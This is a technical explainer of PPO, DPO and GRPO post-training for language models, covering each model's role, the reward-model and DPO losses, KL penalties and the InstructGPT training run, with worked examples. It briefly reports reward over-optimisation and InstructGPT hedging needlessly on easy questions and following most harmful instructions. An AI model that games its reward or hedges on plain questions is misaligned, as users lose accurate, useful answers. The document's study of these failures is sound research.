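# Roles of the policy, old, reference, reward and value models in PPO, DPO and GRPO

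## The five models and the gradient they share

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are three methods for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on a large body of text. They adjust the model so that it produces more of the responses that people prefer or that pass some check. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the oldest of the three, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO later became the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where human judgements supply the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train on the same judgements without reinforcement learning. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced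 GRPO, a variant of PPO that needs less computation, and used it first on mathematics.

PPO, DPO and GRPO use up to five models, and only PPO uses all five. The policy model is the language model being trained. The old policy is the snapshot of it that generated the current batch of responses. The reference model is a fixed copy that training keeps the policy close to. The reward model scores finished responses, and the value model predicts the remaining reward partway through a response. Much of the confusion about these methods arises because the policy, old policy and reference model usually start as copies of the same file.

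### A language model as a policy

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation, so a language model is a policy already: the situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The usual symbol is π_θ, where θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training changes. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the whole response is a product:

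π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) × π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × π_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The log-probability of a response is a sum with one term per token, so PPO, DPO and GRPO can all work token by token even when the score applies to the whole response.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists several ways this setting differs from textbook reinforcement learning. The response normally doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The reward usually arrives once, for the complete response, and implementations rarely discount later rewards against earlier ones. Training also starts from a capable pretrained network, whereas a textbook agent starts from random weights. The reference model is there because training could damage the abilities the pretrained network already has.

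Supervised fine-tuning comes first. A model fresh from pretraining may respond to the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, because it only continues text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect demonstrations (prompts together with good responses) and adjust the weights to raise the log-probability of every demonstration token, with all tokens weighted equally. PPO, DPO and GRPO usually start from the resulting supervised fine-tuned model.

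### From preference pairs to a reward

Rafailov and colleagues point out that judgements of relative quality are often easier to collect than good demonstrations. A developer samples two responses to one prompt and asks a person which is better. The chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l form a preference pair.

A pair is only an ordering, though, and reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Every item i has a hidden positive strength p_i, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as exp(r), so that the score r can be any number, gives

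P(y_w preferred to y_l) = exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. A lead of 0 means a 50 per cent chance of winning the comparison, a lead of 1 means 73 per cent and a lead of 2 means 88 per cent.

The reward model is a network that supplies these scores. It is typically a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Training makes the observed human choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all the pairs,

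loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. The slope of the loss with respect to this score difference is 0.12 in size in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so the pairs that the network still gets wrong have the most influence on the weights. According to Lambert, developers usually go through the comparisons only once, since further passes overfit.

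Only differences between these scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scores also rank all responses to a prompt on a single scale, which human preferences don't always fit. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces their choices. If half the raters love a response that the other half dislike, the fitted scores show a tie. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, which seems right.

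Some tasks need no reward model because a program, called a verifier, can assign the reward by checking the final answer to an arithmetic problem or running tests on code.

### The policy gradient

Suppose each response y to a prompt x has a fixed reward r(y). The policy's expected reward is the sum, over every possible response, of its probability times its reward:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y | x) r(y)

The gradient of J, written ∇J, is a list of slopes, one per weight, and it points towards the change in the weights that raises J fastest. Training estimates it, takes a small step that way and starts again. The obstacle is the sum, which runs over more responses than any computer could enumerate. One identity from calculus gets round it. The slope of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π = π ∇log π, and therefore

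∇J = Σ ∇π_θ(y | x) r(y) = Σ π_θ(y | x) r(y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the policy, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling a few hundred responses, scoring them, multiplying each score by ∇log π_θ for that response, and taking the mean. This doesn't require differentiating the reward, so the scores can come from a verifier, a neural network or a person.

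Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the update takes a form that covers every method here:

update = average of (gradient coefficient) × ∇log π_θ(token)

The second factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make a given token more likely in its context. The gradient coefficient is a number that makes the token more probable if positive and less probable if negative, and its size sets how strongly. Rewards, old policies, reference models and value models affect the policy only through this number and the choice of which tokens to average over.

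The coefficient is 1 in supervised fine-tuning and the reward in the bare policy gradient. PPO uses an advantage multiplied by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the old policy's, and sets the coefficient to zero where clipping applies. GRPO gets its advantage by comparing each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. DPO puts a positive coefficient on the chosen response and an equal negative one on the rejected response. Its update has the same form as the others, but it averages over a fixed set of pairs instead of fresh samples from the policy, so it is not a sampling estimate of the ∇J above.

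### Baselines, values and advantages

A small example shows the arithmetic. One prompt has three possible answers, the single tokens A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The reward is 1 for B and 0 for A and C.

The policy's expected reward at the start is 0.3. B's logit is the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The slope of the sampled answer's log-probability with respect to B's logit is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 when that answer is B, and −0.3 when it is A or C. Multiplying the slope by the reward and averaging gives 0.3 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.21, so on average training raises B's logit.

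The Bradley–Terry model leaves the zero point of the rewards arbitrary, so we could add 10 to every reward. The expected gradient would still be 0.21, because 0.3 × 11 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 10 × 0.3 = 2.31 − 2.10. But each sample would contribute either 7.7 or −3, which raises the variance of one sample's contribution from 0.10 to about 24. A trainer would then need over two hundred times as many samples for the same precision.

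The remedy is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from every reward. It leaves the expected gradient alone because the subtracted part averages to nothing:

Σ π_θ(y | x) b ∇log π_θ(y | x) = b Σ ∇π_θ(y | x) = b ∇ Σ π_θ(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

Probabilities always sum to 1, so no change in the weights can raise all of them together, and a coefficient b that is the same for every response adds nothing to the gradient on average. The proof moves b outside the sum, which is invalid if b varies with the response. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves the token-by-token version, in which the baseline may depend on everything before a token but not on the token itself.

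Subtracting the expected reward as a baseline (0.3, or 10.3 after the shift) makes the coefficients 0.7 for B and −0.3 for A and C. A sample of B adds 0.49 to the slope on B's logit, and a sample of A or C adds 0.09, because lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises B's. The average is still 0.21. The variance is 0.034, a third of its value with the original rewards and about 1/700 of its value with the shifted ones.

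This baseline is called the value, V, and it is the reward the policy can expect from a given position onward. Q is the expected reward once the policy has chosen a particular token, and the advantage is the difference, A = Q − V. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the advantage is always zero; in the example, 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. In a long response, each token has its own advantage. If a half-written solution to a mathematics problem succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but only 20 per cent once the next token is a wrong sign, that token has an advantage of −0.4, even though the reward arrives hundreds of tokens later.

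Nobody knows these expectations exactly, and the methods differ most in whether and how they estimate them. PPO trains a value model to do this, GRPO uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, and DPO does not estimate them.

The value model and the reward model are easy to confuse because both output a number for a piece of text. The reward model learns from human comparisons before the run starts, then scores complete responses. The value model learns during the run from the rewards that the policy's responses receive, and it predicts future reward at every token. Those predictions go out of date as the policy changes, so the value model has to keep training alongside it.

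The effect of an error in the value model's forecast depends on how the forecast is used. If it serves only as a baseline, subtracted from the reward that actually followed, a poor forecast only adds noise to the gradient. Many implementations also substitute the forecast for part of the reward still to come, which reduces the noise but lets the value model's errors bias the gradient. Schulman and colleagues consider this bias the worse problem because more samples can't remove it.

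### Staying near the reference model

If the policy in the example is trained only to maximise expected reward, it ends up answering B every time. That is fine if the reward is right, but a reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons, mostly between responses like those the supervised fine-tuned model writes. The reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy moves further from that kind of text.

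RLHF therefore charges the policy for drifting. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of the log of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference model does:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_θ(y | x) log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise, and swapping the two models generally gives a different number. The objective is then

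expected reward − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where a large β keeps the policy close and a small β leaves it freer to pursue reward. Besides keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate, Rafailov and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving variety, since the policy would otherwise collapse onto single high-reward answers.

This objective has an exact solution. For each response, the quantity to average is r − β log(π_θ / π_ref). Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

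π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

with Z, the sum of all the numerators, there to make the probabilities add to 1. Substituting π* for π_ref turns the objective into

β log Z − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π*)

The first term does not involve the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the policy equals π*. So π* is the optimum, and the maximum score is β log Z.

In the example, A and C keep their weights of 0.5 and 0.2, because exp(0) = 1, and only B's weight grows.

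| | A | B | C | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

For β = 1, B's weight is 0.3 × e = 0.815, the total Z is 1.515, and B's share is 0.54. For β = 0.5, the weight is 0.3 × e² = 2.217 out of 2.917, a share of 0.76. For β = 0.1, the share is 0.9999. A and C have equal rewards, so the optimum keeps the reference model's 5 to 2 ratio between them for every β. Always answering B would earn the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.3) = 1.20, so with β = 1 the net score is −0.20, worse than the 0.30 for no training.

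PPO implementations for language models usually subtract the penalty from the reward and train on r − β log(π_θ / π_ref). At π* with β = 1, this adjusted reward is 0.42 for A, B and C. Subtracting a baseline of 0.42 makes every gradient coefficient zero, so training no longer changes the policy.

Computing Z for a real language model is infeasible because it sums over every possible response, so π* can't be computed directly. PPO and GRPO move towards such an optimum by sampling, but they may stop well short of it because networks and training runs are finite. DPO rearranges the formula so that Z cancels between the two responses in a pair.

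### Roles and weights

The names of the five models refer to roles in a calculation, and one set of weights can fill several roles at once. At the first step of a typical PPO or GRPO run, the policy, the old policy and the reference model are identical copies of the supervised fine-tuned model. The policy generates a batch of responses, and the trainer takes a few gradient steps on them, which update the policy but not the old policy. The trainer then copies the current policy's weights into the old policy and starts the next batch, leaving the reference model unchanged.

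Suppose that after several batches the policy gives B a probability of 0.50, the old policy gives it 0.48 and the reference model still gives it 0.30. The policy's ratio to the old policy is 1.04, which indicates that the current update is small. Its ratio to the reference model is 1.67, which measures the change over the whole run. The old policy generated the batch's responses, and the more the policy changes, the less they represent what it would now write. Limiting the ratio to the old policy keeps each update within what the batch can support, but does little to limit the change over the whole run. If every batch could raise B's probability by a factor of 1.2, seven batches would be enough to take it from 0.30 to 1.

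The old and reference policies are often confused, partly because of how the literature presents them. Both appear in the denominator of a ratio with π_θ, and both stay fixed while the policy is updated. The original PPO paper also includes a variant with a KL penalty weighted by a coefficient β, the same notation used in RLHF, but its penalty measures distance from the old policy. Schulman and colleagues tested this variant on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The best penalty setting averaged 0.74, the best clipping setting 0.82, and training with no limit on the update −0.39. Those policies started from random weights, so they had no earlier competence for a reference model in the later sense to protect. Lambert warns in a note to his PPO code that the log-probabilities saved at sampling time are not those of the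 reference policy, but elsewhere in the same chapter he uses "reference", in quotation marks, for the old policy.

The standard arrangements are as follows.

| Method | Policy model | Old policy | Reference model | Reward model | Value model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | trained | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| PPO | trained | refreshed every batch | frozen | frozen | trained |
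| DPO | trained | absent | frozen | absent | absent |
| GRPO | trained | refreshed every batch | frozen, or refreshed at long intervals | frozen | absent |

A verifier can replace the reward model in PPO or GRPO. Lambert observes that many developers of reasoning models now turn off the KL penalty, which removes the reference model.

The table also lists more networks than a computer has to hold in memory. The old policy is needed only for the probability it gave each token it wrote, and a trainer can save those probabilities as the responses are generated, then discard the old weights. If the trainer takes only one gradient step per batch, the policy and the old policy are identical when the update is computed, so the ratio is exactly 1 and even the saved probabilities are unnecessary. In PPO and GRPO, the reference model normally stays in memory for the whole run because it has to assign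 probabilities to responses the policy writes during training, though it needs none of the extra storage that training a network requires. In DPO the responses are fixed in advance, so a trainer can run the reference model over the whole dataset once, save its log-probabilities and unload it before training begins.

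## InstructGPT: PPO with all five models

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow customers' instructions. GPT-3 continued text well but often didn't do what the user wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the training run, which used all five models and set the pattern for much later work with PPO.

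Before InstructGPT, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had combined a reward model, PPO and a KL penalty to make the smaller GPT-2 continue stories in a chosen style and summarise articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same combination to Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times as large. InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to whatever prompts customers submitted.

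### Labellers, data and models

OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. For another dataset of 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine responses to each. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, so Ouyang and colleagues put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step. The PPO stage used 31,000 customer prompts and needed no human labels because the reward model scored the responses.

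| Role | Parameters | Starting weights | During PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy model | 1.3, 6 or 175 billion | GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations | trained |
| Old policy | same as the policy | copy of the policy | replaced after every 512 responses |
| Reference model | same as the policy | the policy's starting weights | frozen |
| Reward model | 6 billion | GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, then trained on the rankings | frozen |
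| Value model | 6 billion | the reward model | trained |

InstructGPT used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could predict the rankings better, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the value model. Using reward and value models of that size would also have required much more compute. In the largest run, training updated 181 billion parameters (policy and value model) and used another 181 billion that stayed fixed (reference and reward model).

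The policy and the reference model came from a fine-tuning run that made two passes through the demonstrations, with 10 per cent pretraining text mixed in because the team found that this helped PPO. The supervised baseline in the paper's results came from a separate run of 16 passes.

### One batch, from prompt to reward

The run covered 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one response, in 500 batches of 512. Each prompt appeared about eight times.

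At the start of a batch, the policy and the old policy have the same weights. The old policy generates a response to each of the 512 prompts, and the trainer stores the log-probability of every token. The reward model takes each prompt with its finished response and outputs one score, shifted so that the labellers' demonstrations average zero. The reference model only computes the probability it assigns to each token in those responses.

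The trainer combines these numbers into a reward for each token. Write s_t for the prompt plus the tokens that come before y_t. Then every token receives

r_t = −β log( π_old(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) )

and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Added up over the response, this is the score minus β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response. (The log-ratio of the sampled token is one of several ways to estimate the KL divergence, which a later section compares.)

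InstructGPT used β = 0.02. The KL term therefore lowers the reward by 0.02 × log 2 = 0.014 for a token that is twice as probable under the old policy as under the reference model, and raises it by the same amount for a token that is half as probable. Over 200 tokens at double the reference probability, the reduction adds up to 2.8, which is large compared with typical scores. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the Reddit experiment from scratch and plotted the rewards for one summary. The end token got 4.50 from the reward model, and every other token got only its small KL term. Their code gives a fixed −1 to any response without an end token, because the reward model learned to score only at that position.

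These rewards are fixed once the batch has been sampled, and no gradient flows through them. That looks like a mistake, because the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities. Differentiating the full objective shows why it is harmless:

∇ Σ π_θ ( r − β log(π_θ / π_ref) ) = Σ ∇π_θ ( r − β log(π_θ / π_ref) ) − β Σ π_θ ∇log π_θ

The final sum equals ∇ Σ π_θ = ∇1 = 0, by the same identity that allows a baseline. Treating the penalty as a constant therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged at the first gradient step of a batch. At later steps the stored penalty is slightly out of date, because it measures the drift of the old policy rather than the current one.

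In the summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues found that small changes in β had large effects. They trained three policies from the same starting model against the same reward model, and the policies ended at KL divergences from the reference model of 3.8 with β at 0.10, 9.4 with β at 0.07 and 19.0 with β at 0.05. Ziegler and colleagues had found that runs with identical β could end at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, by at most 2 per cent at a time, to hold the divergence at a target, whereas InstructGPT kept β fixed.

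*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that a fixed β was usual by then, and used 0.05 in most of its runs. It traces the adjustable β to the original PPO algorithm, although β there controlled distance from the old policy.

The penalty is there partly to limit over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while people like the responses less. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only the style of a continuation.

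### Generalised advantage estimation

The value model now reads the batch. Before each token it outputs V(s_t), a forecast of the rewards still to come, with KL penalties already deducted. Comparing consecutive forecasts shows how much each token changed the outlook:

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where V after the last token is zero. If the forecasts were exact, δ_t would be the token's advantage. They aren't, so PPO implementations use generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues set out in their 2015 paper. It adds the later changes in outlook with shrinking weights:

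Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The hat marks an estimate. γ is the discount on later rewards, which InstructGPT left at 1, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far to trust the value model. With λ = 0, the estimate is δ_t alone, which has little noise but is biased by any error in the two forecasts. With λ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the reward that actually followed minus V(s_t). The forecast is then only a baseline, so its errors add no bias, but the estimate is noisier because it depends on the random sampling of every later token. Ouyang and colleagues list no λ among their settings. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.95, as did Huang and colleagues.

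Take a three-token answer to a mathematics problem that turns out wrong and earns 0, and leave out the KL penalty.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the token | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | −0.400 | +0.100 | −0.300 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | −0.576 | −0.185 | −0.300 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | −0.600 | −0.200 | −0.300 |

Token 1 lowered the expected reward the most, and it has the most negative advantage in every row. Token 2 raised the expected reward slightly. Its advantage is therefore positive with λ = 0, but with λ = 0.95 training makes the token less likely because the answer still failed. If token 2 does help, other responses that contain it will succeed more often, and the error will average out over many samples.

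A λ of 0.95 suits short responses. In a token's advantage estimate, the temporal-difference error from 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6 per cent. In a long response, the estimates for early tokens therefore depend almost entirely on the value model's predictions. VAPO was later designed to fix this weakness.

Before the update, Huang and colleagues also rescale the advantages to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The size of a token's coefficient then depends on how its advantage compares with others in the batch, not on the scale of the reward model's scores.

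### The clipped objective

The trainer splits the 512 responses into eight minibatches of 64 and takes one gradient step on each. It then copies the policy's weights into the old policy and samples new responses. The whole run took about 4,000 gradient steps. Stiennon and colleagues went through each batch four times, which gives more updates per sample but lets the policy drift further from the old policy that generated the responses.

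The importance ratio measures this drift for each token:

ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t)

It is exactly 1 at the first step. Huang and colleagues turn off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it would make the ratio differ from 1 before any learning had happened. PPO then maximises

average of min( ρ_t Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t )

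where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearer limit. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, the value that had scored best in the robotics tests of the original PPO paper.

The gradient coefficient follows from the identity ∇ρ = ρ ∇log π_θ. Where the minimum picks the unclipped product, the coefficient is the advantage times the ratio. Where it picks the clipped product and the ratio lies outside the range, the objective is a constant and the coefficient is zero. Lambert goes through all six combinations of advantage sign and ratio region. With advantages of +1 and −1 and ε = 0.2, examples of their coefficients are:

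| | ρ = 0.7, below the range | ρ = 1.1, inside it | ρ = 1.3, above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage +1 | +0.7 | +1.1 | 0 (clipped) |
| Advantage −1 | 0 (clipped) | −1.1 | −1.3 |

In both clipped cells, the update has already made a good token 30 per cent more probable or a bad one 30 per cent less probable. That is far enough in the right direction, so the clipped term provides no further gradient for that token.

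In the opposite corners, the token's probability has moved the wrong way. This can happen because all tokens share the same weights, so raising one token's probability can lower another's. A good token at ρ = 0.7 has an unclipped product of 0.7 and a clipped product of 0.8. The minimum is 0.7, which still has a gradient, so training can raise the token's probability again. If the objective used only the clipped product, the coefficient would be zero and the token would get no correction.

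Clipping therefore works on only one side. A token with an advantage of −1 whose probability has grown fivefold gets a coefficient of −5, which the formula doesn't cap.

Clipping removes a token's own contribution to the gradient, but gradients from other tokens can still move its ratio past the limit. A single update is still typically small. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues traced the objective along the first update for a simulated hopping robot and found that it peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old policy.

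### The value loss

The same responses train the value model. Its loss is a squared error,

average of ( V(s_t) − R_t )²

where the target R_t is the reward that followed from token t onward, net of KL penalties. Implementations with generalised advantage estimation often use Â_t plus the forecast made at sampling time, which is the same thing when γ and λ are both 1.

The original PPO paper allowed the policy and the value model to share a network. A shared network needs one objective that contains both the clipped term and the value loss, with a coefficient to balance them. The paper also added an optional bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. Stiennon and colleagues used two separate networks because updates to a shared one could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. InstructGPT also used separate networks and gave the value model its own learning rate. Huang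 and colleagues also clip the value loss. Their trainer computes the squared error once with the value model's new forecast and once with that forecast held within 0.2 of the old one, then uses the larger.

Initializing the value model from the reward model is convenient because the reward model already turns text into a number. But it learned to produce a meaningful number only at the end token. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the final score was 0.65, while outputs at earlier tokens went as low as −7.04. A value model with these weights starts out predicting values that are far too low in the middle of a response, and training has to correct this. Huang and colleagues still recommend this initialization because, they say, it improves the first gradients the policy receives.

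### PPO on the three-answer example

In the earlier example, the prompt has three one-token answers, where B earns 1 and A and C earn 0. Here β is 0.1, but the penalty is zero at the start because the policy equals the reference model. A well-trained value model predicts 0.3, which gives the same advantages as the earlier baseline: +0.7 for B and −0.3 for A and C. Since each answer has only one token, λ has no effect.

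Some batches later, the policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13. B is now more probable than under the reference model, so its reward is reduced by 0.1 × log(0.54/0.30) = 0.059. A and C are less probable than under the reference model, so their rewards each increase by about 0.04. The average of the adjusted rewards, weighted by the policy's probabilities, gives a value of 0.53.

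| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Start: reward after penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Start: advantage | −0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| Later: probability | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Later: reward after penalty | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Later: advantage | −0.49 | +0.41 | −0.48 |

B's advantage has shrunk mainly because the policy now chooses B more than half the time, so B exceeds the average by less. The penalty has reduced it very little. These probabilities are optimal for β = 1, but with β = 0.1 training continues until the policy almost always chooses B.

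If the value model had lagged and still forecast 0.30, B's advantage would be +0.64 and A's would be −0.26. The average policy gradient would be the same, but a sample of B would have far more influence than a sample of A. The value loss on a sample of B would be (0.30 − 0.94)² = 0.41, and a gradient step on it would raise the forecast.

The coefficient also changes within a batch. If one gradient step raises the probability of B from 0.54 to 0.60, the ratio is 1.11 and the next sample of B has a coefficient of 0.41 × 1.11 = 0.46. Once the probability passes 0.648, the ratio exceeds 1.2 and the coefficient drops to zero.

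In the first batch, B can still exceed the limit. Samples of B stop contributing once its probability passes 0.36, but samples of A and C keep their negative coefficients until A falls below 0.40 and C below 0.16. By then B has reached 0.44, a ratio of 1.47.

### The pretraining term

PPO made the models worse at some things GPT-3 could do. Scores fell on several public tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax. To reduce it they added a term to the objective:

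γ × average of log π_θ(pretraining text)

This γ is the weight on the pretraining term, set to 27.8, and is unrelated to the discount factor γ. The term applies ordinary supervised training, with the same positive coefficient for every token. The trainer used eight pretraining examples for each PPO episode and added the PPO and pretraining gradients before each step. The paper calls this method PPO-ptx and uses "InstructGPT" to mean the PPO-ptx models unless stated otherwise.

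The extra term reduced the drops in performance on all the tests, and the model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. It still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, on SQuAD and in translation. Raising β instead cut the reward substantially and never fully recovered the scores on DROP and SQuAD. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference model gave similar results. Part of the reason may be that the KL penalty covers only the policy's responses to customer prompts, so it doesn't directly penalize changes elsewhere, while the pretraining text covers a much wider range.

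### Results with labellers

In 85 ± 3 per cent of comparisons, labellers preferred the responses of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3. The figure fell to 71 ± 4 per cent when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions. Labellers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

These comparisons overstate PPO's effect, since supervised fine-tuning had already improved the model before PPO began. A better measure is the comparison with the 175-billion-parameter supervised baseline, which InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2 per cent of the time. Even that figure combines the effect of PPO with the effect of extra data, because InstructGPT's training used rankings for 33,000 prompts and the baseline's did not. It supports the whole procedure of ranking, reward model and PPO, but it can't show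 that PPO was the best way to use the rankings.

Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the gain was not limited to the people who supplied the data. The reward model also generalised fairly well to new labellers. It predicted the choices of labellers in its training set 72.4 per cent of the time and those of other labellers 69.6 per cent of the time. Two training labellers agreed with each other only 72.6 per cent of the time, so the reward model had little room to do better.

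On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It gave about a quarter fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but about as many without that request. Measures of social bias did not improve. Supervised fine-tuning and PPO for the largest model together used less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

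Some of the faults probably came from the reward. InstructGPT often hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because their instructions encouraged labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the reward model learned to score hedged answers higher in general.

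The labellers' priorities also affected the model's behaviour. They put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when ranking responses for training, but reversed that order in the final evaluations. The model followed most harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

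## Direct preference optimization: training from pairs with a reference model

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without the separate reward model that InstructGPT used. The only other network it uses is the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the KL-regularised objective that PPO maximises for language models, so in theory both methods have the same target policy.

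### From the optimal policy to a loss

Recall that the KL-regularised objective has the optimum

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z is infeasible to compute, so Rafailov and colleagues went in the other direction, from the optimal policy back to the reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z cancels:

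P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log( π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Nobody knows π*, so DPO puts the policy in its place and adjusts the weights until the raters' choices are as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimises

loss = −log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) )

where r̂(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward r̂ in place of the network's score. The implicit reward is positive for responses that are more probable under the policy than under the reference model, and negative for those that are less probable.

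In the three-answer example with β = 1, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.33 and B 0.54, compared with 0.50 and 0.30 under the reference model. The implicit rewards, computed from the unrounded probabilities, are −0.42 for A and 0.58 for B. They differ by 1, as the true rewards do, and each is lower than the true reward by log Z = 0.42.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any set of preferences a reward model could, as long as the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. They also extend the loss to rankings of more than two responses.

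### The gradient

The slope of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and the reference model's probabilities are constants. One step of training therefore moves the weights along

β σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) × ( ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x) )

Every token of the preferred response gets the gradient coefficient βσ(r̂_l − r̂_w), and every token of the rejected response gets its negative. The factor σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) is close to 1 when the implicit reward strongly favors the rejected response and close to 0 when it strongly favors the preferred one. An appendix to the DPO paper swaps the two terms inside σ, which would reverse this behavior, but the main text is correct. The paper that introduced GRPO later listed this coefficient alongside those of PPO and GRPO.

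Only the policy changes during training, and the frozen reference model contributes two log-probabilities per pair. DPO has no old policy or importance ratio because the dataset is fixed, and no value model because it doesn't estimate token-level advantages.

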